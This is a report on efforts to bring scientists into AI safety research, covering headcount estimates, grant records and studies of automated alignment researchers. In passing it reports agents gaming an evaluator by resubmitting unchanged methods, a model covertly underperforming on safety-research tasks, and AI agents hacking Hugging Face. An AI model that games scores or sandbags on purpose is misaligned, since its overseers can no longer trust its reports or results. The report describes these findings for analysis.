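# Recruiting scientists into AI safety research: funding, training and public advocacy

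## What AI safety research is and how a field recruits

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. These harms range from chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's false beliefs, to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, to systems that escape the control of the people who run them. Since the mid-2010s, charitable funders, training programmes and some well-known scientists have tried to bring more researchers into the field. It has grown, but so has AI as a whole, and it is hard to tell how much of the field's growth these efforts caused.

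AI safety research consists of technical work on how people build and test AI systems, and governance research on the rules and institutions around those systems. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a technical example that needs no mathematics. A company wants its recommendation system to benefit users but never defines "benefit", and scores the system by how long people stay on the platform. Content that leaves them angry or addicted then scores well. Working out a better definition, and a way to measure it, counts as safety research.

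A more typical project starts from a fault in a language model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) addresses ten such faults, including deception (under pressure, the model states something it knows to be false) and sycophancy (it gives up the truth to agree with the user). The method is to score the model on standard tests, retrain it, and score it again on a test not used in the retraining, while checking that it has kept its general abilities. Other researchers work on interpretability, the study of how a model represents concepts internally. Levine writes that, at present, engineers can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the text it produces while reasoning. Investigators relied on such text after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

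Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* mentions a California law that makes the biggest AI companies report publicly how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. A governance researcher might ask what such a report has to contain to be useful, or how an outsider could check it.

Definitions of AI safety research vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers only technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It excludes policy research but includes societal resilience, such as responding to incidents. A count of researchers based on that definition would miss most governance specialists.

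People do this work in frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), in universities, in nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Much of the field developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem. A physicist or mathematician who wants to switch therefore probably has to learn new institutions as well as a new subject.

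Two measures recur in this report. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers count as one, and a professor who spends one day a week on the subject counts as 0.2. Research allocation is the division of scientists' time and research money among topics, so a field that adds people quickly can still lose share if other fields grow faster.

### Money, training and public advocacy

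Field-building is work that enlarges a research field, as opposed to the research itself. It includes training, events, career advice and grants. Some funders call it capacity-building.

Funding pays for salaries, computing time and new organisations. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation says its technical safety, security and field-building grants are on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so money alone is evidently not enough.

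Training ranges from short online courses to fellowships, which are paid, selective programmes of weeks or months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. Chen and colleagues did their study in one such fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes fellowships as an effective model for junior researchers but finds that they share the field's narrow range of methods, and that past grants went mainly to technical work.

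Public advocacy means the speeches, interviews, open letters and resignations that scientists use to try to change what others do. People who are not scientists also make appeals. Rodriguez, who hosts a careers podcast, asks listeners working on other causes to make a plan within the week and apply for several safety jobs before Christmas. Levine, a mathematician, appeals to other mathematicians by ending each section of his survey with an open problem that a newcomer to AI safety could attempt.

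### From hearing of the problem to staying

For the field to gain a researcher, someone has to hear of the problem, judge it important, find a way in, get paid, and stay. Advocacy mainly helps with the first two steps. Training helps people find a way in, and a good course may also persuade someone who arrived unsure. Funding matters most for the last two steps, though it also pays for courses and podcasts.

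Some invented numbers show why the order matters. Suppose 10,000 scientists hear a talk, 1,000 of them judge the problem important enough to consider a move, 200 apply to a fellowship, 50 get a place and 40 are still in the field three years later. If the audience doubles but the fellowship still has 50 places, the number of new researchers barely changes. The programme can pick from 400 applicants instead of 200, which may improve the quality of those it takes, but it has to reject 350 people instead of 150.

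Something like this seems to happen. 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit behind Rodriguez's podcast, reports in *building the field of ai safety* that one round of a three-month policy fellowship drew thousands of applications. According to Rodriguez, colleagues who advise would-be switchers find that, reasonably often, people also drop out without being rejected, once they see how much work the move takes.

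Other employers want the same people. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes a four-month post that pays scientists with doctorates between $100,000 and $167,000 to build datasets and tests that help Anthropic's model, Claude, reason about hard scientific problems. The article does not call the post safety research. A chemist newly interested in AI could easily take it.

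### The case for recruiting, and the doubts

The basic argument for recruiting is that the problem is large and few people work on it, so one more researcher should make more difference here than in a crowded field. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers on catastrophic risks at about 600 in 2025, a small fraction of those in AI research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute finds that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work and tests whether IT consultancies could supply that talent.

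80,000 Hours also argues that an hour spent helping others enter the field may enable many hours of research. That is plausible, but many of those who make the case for recruiting also fund or run it. Rodriguez names Coefficient Giving as one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders. Coefficient Giving also supports MATS Research, which runs a leading fellowship.

However, interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders suggest that the field has too few mentors. MATS Research concluded that each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, which shuts out many beginners from training programmes. MATS Research acknowledges that the interviews yielded impressions, not statistics. If these are right, the field is short of senior scientists and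 research managers. Research managers are experienced people who supervise and support researchers, often without leading the research.

Recruits may also end up speeding AI development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want, and it later made chatbots commercially useful. *What just happened?* argues more generally that research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-building can steer people into harmful work but thinks, based largely on its own experience, that this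 is much rarer than the good outcomes.

Machines may also take over the work. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers from an AI model and set them to reduce the ten faults. On all seven faults for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 paid to the humans. The comparison favours the machines, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. All the faults also had public benchmarks, which much safety work lacks. Even so, the organisations that MATS Research interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and more for people with the judgement to choose research directions. Someone who starts a doctorate now may finish after that shift, if it happens.

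### Who would have come anyway

A language school reports that 12 of the 20 people who finished its Italian course moved to Italy within a year. Some of them surely enrolled because they had already decided to move. The course's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the course, so people who would have moved anyway don't count toward it. If the school also admitted only its keenest applicants, its graduates would move to Italy more often than the applicants it rejected, even if the teaching were useless. This difference is called a selection effect because it comes from whom the school chose rather than from what it taught them.

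A lottery for places would separate the moves a course causes from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose 40 people apply and the school draws lots for 20 places. If 12 of the winners and 10 of the losers move into AI safety research, the best estimate is that the course caused two of the 12 moves. With numbers this small, even that difference could be due to chance.

Claims about recruiting have the same problem. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours assumes that the courses made each of the 1,000 about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is a guess, which 80,000 Hours presents as cautious. Assuming 2% would give 20 careers and assuming 50% would give 500, and the job figures don't show which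 estimate is closest.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *the ai people have been right a lot* doubts that the safety community made much difference to interpretability, since AI companies had a commercial reason to study their own models anyway.

### Why the years since 2023 are hard to read

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and began to warn publicly about AI. The same month, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside alignment research that December.

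A physics student might have tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, read about Hinton's warnings that spring and won a funded place a year later. Any one of these might have been decisive, or it might have taken all three, and the student may not know which. The three are also connected, because ChatGPT's success gave the warnings a larger audience and gave governments a reason to spend. It also made commercial AI jobs more attractive, which drew some people away from safety research. An upturn in the number of safety researchers in 2023 is consistent with all of these explanations.

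80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the rise of large language models, but thinks the field would have grown much less without field-building. It cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. This is decent evidence that such projects influence many people who enter the field. It does not show that field-building caused 60% of the growth, because several factors can be important to one person's choice, and the survey did not include people who encountered the same arguments and stayed away.

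We would learn more from cases of uneven exposure, such as a discipline that heard the warnings late or applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Such comparisons are rare, so most of the available evidence addresses only part of the question.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Headcounts | How many people work in the field, and how fast it grows | Why they came |
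| Grant records | Who paid whom, when and for what | What the recipients would have done without the grant; what companies spend internally |
| Graduate outcomes | Where fellows work afterwards | How many would be there anyway, unless there is a fair comparison group |
| Case reports | The order of events around one speech or resignation, and the reasons people give | How typical the case is |
| Publication counts | Shifts of topic across thousands of researchers | Unpublished company work; whether authors changed their research or only its label |
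| Surveys | What scientists believe and say they would do | What they then do |
| Experiments | Whether a message or an offer changes a response, if chance decides who receives it | Whether the change lasts long enough to alter a career, unless the follow-up is long |
| Studies of other sciences | How readily researchers have changed direction for money or a cause | Whether AI, with its high pay and fast pace, works the same way |

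## Headcounts: how many people work on AI safety

Stephen McAleese has probably produced the fullest public count of the field. He estimated its size at about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025. Both totals are sums of guesses about individual organisations, so their reliability depends on how he made those guesses.

### How McAleese counted

He started with a list of organisations. For the 2025 count, he searched with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that browses the web and reports what it finds, then visited the organisations' websites. He kept one list for technical research and another for non-technical work, which covers governance research, policy and advocacy.

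He then estimated the FTEs at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. He calls the final number an intuitive guess. At large companies and broad institutes he tried to count only safety staff, and estimated 30 technical FTEs at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI.

The technical list had 70 organisations with 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. The non-technical list had 45 organisations with 489 FTEs. He rounded the totals to 600 and 500.

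Finally, he plotted the totals for each year since 2010 and fitted curves to them. He had no old staff lists, so he gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year back to its founding. An exponential curve fitted the technical totals best, with FTEs growing by 21% a year and organisations by 24%. A straight line fitted the non-technical totals well, although growth sped up around 2023.

### How fast the field grew

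The two headline counts imply faster growth than the fitted curve. Technical FTEs doubled in three years, a compound rate of about 26% a year.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Together | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The gap between 26% and 21% arises partly because the curve covers 15 years, and the field grew slowly for the first ten. Backdating also flattens the curve, because it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company started. One reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide then worked on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his model's figure of about 50 was too high. His 2022 model instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding, and it produced a growth rate of 28%.

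The two counts behind the 26% figure used different lists. In 2025 McAleese included organisations that had existed in 2022 but that he had left out of his earlier count. Adding up the 2025 entries for every technical organisation that existed in 2022 gives about 400 FTEs for that year instead of 300. Growth from 400 to 620 is only about 15% a year. That is surely too low, since it assumes that those organisations have hired no one since 2022. The true rate for technical work is probably between 15% and 26%.

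The 71% growth figure for non-technical work is much less reliable. McAleese counted about 4 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with a broad interest in AI and society, in 2022 and 25 in 2025. A member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of the 25 did relevant work, which would reduce the number to about 6, so most of the centre's apparent growth came from how people were counted. One reader also disputed the 2022 total for the field, cutting it from 93 to about 55 after going through an early version of the list. Starting from 55, the field would have more than doubled every year.

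Some of the growth is real. The European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute did not exist in 2022, and they account for 75 of the 400 non-technical FTEs added by 2025. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles also rose from 45 to over 300, but this is weaker evidence because researchers can add the label without changing what they study.

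### Who the count leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety group at Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many university researchers do safety work without using the name or belonging to an organisation that uses it. He also estimated that his own centre, which does use the name, had 18 technical FTEs, compared with 10 in the table. McAleese accepted the general point. Someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods does not appear in his count.

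Readers also found organisations missing, particularly in China. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. McAleese corrected the duplication, and a revised version of the count has 604 active technical FTEs.

McAleese's estimates for earlier years have tended to rise with each revision. In 2022 he estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. One reader took this to mean that he keeps discovering people who were there all along, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50–100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied, correctly, that backdating explains part of the rise, but he also said that he had added organisations, as the reader suspected.

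The definition of safety work also broadened. In 2022 McAleese counted only work meant to reduce existential risk. The 2025 technical list includes companies that protect AI products from attack, and the non-technical list includes campaigners such as PauseAI, with 20 FTEs, as well as researchers. A count limited to research on existential risk would be well below 500.

The technical figure is probably too low, and the non-technical one may well be too high. These errors would partly cancel, so the total of 1,100 could still be roughly right. Transformer's figure of about 600 full-time researchers in 2025 matches McAleese's technical count but may come from it, so it is weak evidence that the count is right.

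### A count of company staff in 2026

No recount of the whole field seems to have appeared in 2026. At 40% growth, the field would have reached about 1,500 FTEs by the autumn, but that rate is doubtful. One forecast is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than the total in the 2025 count.

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reports a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would not tell Olson how many they had, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count them. Using LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, the firm identified 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees.

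Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times McAleese's 40. His total for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was 105 FTEs, technical and non-technical. Replacing that with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. Hiring in the months between the two counts may explain some of the difference. Glass.ai also included more kinds of people, such as temporary fellows and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws.

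The three companies that responded still called the estimates too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. This is a reasonable objection to counting job titles, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may not have "safety" in her title. But it is hard to give the objection much weight while the companies withhold their own figures.

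### Hinton's 99 to 1

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told the Collision conference in Toronto that 99 very smart people were trying to make AI better for every one trying to stop it from taking over. He added, "And maybe you want it more balanced" (Web Summit, *Godfather of AI*).

If Hinton's 99-to-1 ratio were exact, 1,100 safety FTEs would imply about 109,000 people on the other side of it. But he was speaking two years before that count, when the field had perhaps 560 FTEs, which would imply about 55,000.

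The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University independently estimated the size of the larger group. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs in postings, then used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate that about 519,000 people held such jobs in the United States as of March 2026. That is roughly 470 for each of the 1,100 people in McAleese's estimate, and including other countries would raise the ratio.

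However, CSET's definition is wider than Hinton's description. It includes people who fine-tune and deploy AI systems as well as those who design and train them. An engineer who adapts an existing model to sort a bank's complaints would probably qualify, though she is not making AI better in the sense that worries Hinton. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, counted more narrowly in 2022 and estimated that more than 100,000 researchers were working on AI capabilities. He compared that with about 100 technical safety researchers, a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. McAleese thought 100,000 was far too high because he would count only those who advance the state of the art.

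| Comparison | Safety | Others | Others per safety worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at four frontier AI companies, 2026 (Glass.ai) | 373 | about 10,600 | 28 |
| US AI developers, 2026 (CSET), and all safety FTEs worldwide, 2025 (McAleese) | 1,100 | 519,000 | 470 |
| US AI developers, 2026 (CSET), and technical safety FTEs worldwide, 2025 (McAleese) | 600 | 519,000 | 865 |

Hinton's ratio falls inside this range, but the range is so wide that almost any large round number would fit. He cited no count, and the remark is best read as a figure of speech for "nearly everyone". In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he makes the same point without a number, asking young researchers to compare how many people work on each side and consider where they could make the most impact.

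The imbalance itself is well supported. Even at 28 to 1, where the 28 include lawyers and salespeople, safety is a small minority of the work. Its share may also be shrinking. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, much faster than McAleese's total, and the safety field's share of published papers is another reason to ask whether safety is falling behind.

These ratios don't show how many safety researchers would be enough, and Hinton's phrase "more balanced" doesn't specify a number. People discussing McAleese's count compared the field with the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and with the discovery of the law of gravitation, which was the work of one person, Newton.

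### Counting people when AI does some of the work

A headcount measures research capacity only if people do the research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits progress on alignment. They built AI agents to work on one open problem, training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers. If agents like these can take on a large part of the field's work, 1,100 people with many agents might do more than 5,000 people without them.

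*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests this on a wider set of problems. The August 2026 study covers ten faults in language models and was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to faults that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

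The automated researchers are agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, four agents first survey the published literature. Five others then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, going through the same cycle many times:

1. An agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and chooses a training method to try.
2. It writes the method up as a short paper before seeing any result, so that it cannot change its explanation afterwards.
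3. A separate AI monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum and leaderboard that all five agents can read.

The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model is truthful in 40% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. Each fault has three to five tests. The evaluator combines their scores with a geometric mean, so failing to improve on just one test makes the overall score zero. The evaluator also rejects methods that make the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

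The top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults in a further test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For the human comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had published a paper on at least one of the faults and had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average). Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and scored. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents surpassed the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

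Some of the figures make this lead look bigger than it was. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 85% comes from the agents' best methods and the 20% is the average of six human proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

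The total costs are also closer than the hourly rates of $4 and $150. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, excluding the chips, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The agents are still cheaper, especially since several researchers worked on most of the faults, but they rely on trying far more things.

Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas. They read it as evidence for dividing the work so that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also caution that the 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that the findings may not carry over to open-ended work that nobody knows how to score.

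In another comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. But both groups still depended on human research, because they began by reading literature that people had written. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods built on one published technique. The agents were good at improving existing ideas, which is valuable, but people had to come up with those ideas first.

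Converting this kind of labour into FTEs gives silly answers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 forty-hour weeks, so the five agents on one fault would count as 21 FTEs. They might achieve more than 21 people on a problem with a good test, but nothing if the problem has no such test. Their work also needs checking. The study's monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A model may also work better on some subjects than others. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports OpenAI's finding that the model completed about 10% of the graded items on tasks framed as safety research and 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

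Automation also helps capabilities research, the other side of Hinton's ratio. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models already contribute to the development of their successors. The balance between safety and capabilities may therefore come to depend more on how each company divides its computing power than on how many people work on each. Outsiders know even less about how companies divide computing power than about staff numbers. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a safety team in 2023 and dissolved the team within a year.

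Headcount is still the right measure of recruitment, since recruitment depends on people deciding to change fields, but it is already a worse measure of how much safety research gets done than it was in 2022. A more useful count would separate people who choose problems, build tests and check results from those who mainly run experiments, because the study suggests that agents can replace much more of the work of running experiments. McAleese's tables sort people by organisation and research topic, so they don't show how many of the 600 technical FTEs do each kind of work.

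## Grant records: who pays and how fast funding has grown

Funding for AI safety research has grown much faster than the number of people in the field, which McAleese's headcounts imply has grown by roughly 40% a year. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026. Much of this growth is visible in public grant records, but the totals often combine money that researchers have received with money that donors have only promised.

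### From the first grants to the FTX collapse

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made one of its first AI safety grants in August 2015. Good Ventures' grant page, *Future of Life Institute*, records $1,186,000 for a research competition that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was running with money from Elon Musk. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The couple still supply most of Coefficient's money.

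AI safety funding stayed small for several years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. The 2019 figure covers only donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to give money and choose careers. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Its annual figures vary widely because it often makes large multi-year grants, such as $11 million in 2021 for five years of work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

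In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year and possibly $1 billion. According to the wiki entry *Future Fund*, the fund made grants worth about $100 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its AI safety grants at about $32 million by August, roughly 70% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the subject in all of 2023. That figure may be too high, because the fund may never have paid some of the grants.

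FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund had resigned the day before and apologised in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many promised grants (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). The bankruptcy also forced many recipients to return money they had received after 11 August. A group that had hired a researcher relying on a Future Fund grant might have had to find the salary elsewhere and repay what it had already spent.

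### Coefficient Giving's commitments

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Very large grants account for much of the increase. Coefficient approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation where Geoffrey Irving will lead alignment research. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three grants total about $300 million.

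Commitments of this kind take years to pay out. Redwood and Epoch will together receive about $58 million a year if the payments are even, but a total of commitments counts all $138 million at once. Researchers will probably spend well below $1 billion in 2026, and some of the growth in funding will reach them only in 2027 and 2028.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by the crowdfunding platform Manifund, adds up the entries in Coefficient's public database for the two most relevant funds and gets $409 million for 2025. That is more than Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, probably because one of the funds also covers other catastrophic risks. In the autumn, the database showed only $287 million from the same two funds for 2026, because it lags and leaves out some of the biggest grants, including Resolution's. The database alone would therefore suggest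 that Coefficient was giving less than in 2025.

### The other charitable funders

Manifund also estimates what twelve other funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026, though it describes many of the figures as best guesses. The last column below shows how much of the 2026 funding had been made public by 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Public record for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
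| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Over $130m in preparation in June; no list of grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Has removed the $200m target from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A plan to give "up to" this amount |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100m | Over $60m "mobilized" by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | $63.1m recommended in 115 grants |
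| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | No results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | $2.8m itemised, through one of its channels |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | No winners announced for three calls |
| BlueDot Impact | almost $0 | $11m | $9.2m in 1,276 grants, almost all from 2026 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | about $10m | €50m promised over three to seven years |
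| Manifund | $6m | $8m | $7.1m given |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | No grants |

The funding expected for 2026 is about $850 million, more than five times the known total for 2025. But itemised public records cover only about $80 million of this, mostly recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Some funders have surely made grants that they haven't published. The rest of the $850 million is a forecast, and the FTX episode is a good reason not to assume that all of it will be paid.

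The table also double-counts some money that passes from one funder to another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100–200 grants a year, with a median of about $25,000 for AI safety, which suited individuals and small groups. It recorded only 20 grants in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, had published no grants by November. BlueDot has filled much of the gap, partly through grants for people changing careers. A newcomer looking for a few months' pay may still have found it harder to get in 2025 than in 2023, although the field as a whole had far more money.

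### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

Most foundations decide on grants one at a time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, instead uses a method called the S-process. Several evaluators put numbers on every application, and software turns their numbers into a proposed allocation. The details vary between rounds, but in outline it works like this:

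1. An organisation applies. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, can make quick early grants from budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each. One of these grants guarantees a place in the main round, and over 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one.
2. The evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, read the applications and discuss them. In 2026 there were twelve, all part-time.
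3. Each evaluator states how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant gets more. The first $100,000 might hire a badly needed researcher and the fifth might pay for a nicer office.
4. The funder decides how much money to place behind each evaluator's judgement.
5. The software lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, a small slice of one evaluator's budget goes to the applicant for which that evaluator values the next slice most, given everything the applicant has received so far.
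6. The evaluators look at the result, argue about it and revise their numbers, and the software runs again.
7. The funder makes the final decision.

A made-up example shows why the turns matter. Two evaluators, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each to divide among three applicants in slices of $100,000. They value the first, second and third slices as follows:

| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 1 |
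| Y | 5, 4, 1 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 0 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to X, which she values at 10. Ben gives $100,000 to Y, which he values at 8. Ana's best option is now to give X a second $100,000, which she values at 6, so she does. Ben values a second $100,000 for Y at only 3, so he gives his last $100,000 to Z, which he values at 5. X ends up with $200,000, and Y and Z with $100,000 each.

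If the software had averaged the two sets of numbers, Z would have got nothing, because its first slice averages 2.5 and Y's second slice averages 3.5. Compared with averaging, taking turns therefore favours applicants with one enthusiastic supporter over those whom everyone quite likes. Experts in this field disagree about which research is useful, which is a good reason to back some projects that most of them would reject. SFF seems to use some averaging as well, since it attributes $10.4 million of its 2026 recommendations to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender".

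The drawback is that one evaluator can back something that the others consider harmful. The 2026 round ran into roughly this problem. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended did not go forward. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. It also withdrew one recommendation after it was announced because of the recipient's public statements, so a published SFF recommendation does not guarantee payment.

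The round's organisers had estimated that they would recommend $14–28 million, but they recommended $63.1 million. Half of that went through a track called Freedom, for which they had expected to recommend $2–4 million.

### Government and company money

Government, companies and charities have jointly funded Britain's largest open competition for alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of over £27 million to more than 60 projects, each worth between £50,000 and £1 million. Recipients can also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. The government did not say how much of the £27 million came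 from taxpayers.

When it announced the awards in February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a newer, American programme run jointly by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The programme will pay universities to study interpretability, adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail) and control (how to keep a system's performance reliable). Its purpose is also different, as DARPA hopes the work will help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster. The methods overlap with those of AI safety research, but a researcher who worries that governments are already adopting AI too fast may not want to take part.

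Matthew Marge, AI Forge's programme manager, said in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) that projects would receive $750,000 to $3 million or more for up to a year. Universities could apply until 6 November 2026 for one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The US Department of War put the programme at $40 million, enough for about 27 awards of that size, in an announcement that appeared in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *United States*. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026, but no active projects.

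AI companies have given some grants to outside researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to academics, graduate students, nonprofits and independent researchers. Two months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had announced a separate $10 million fund. Manifund reports that the Forum's fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025 and now appears to be winding down. Companies have mostly paid for safety research by employing people themselves, and they don't publish what that costs.

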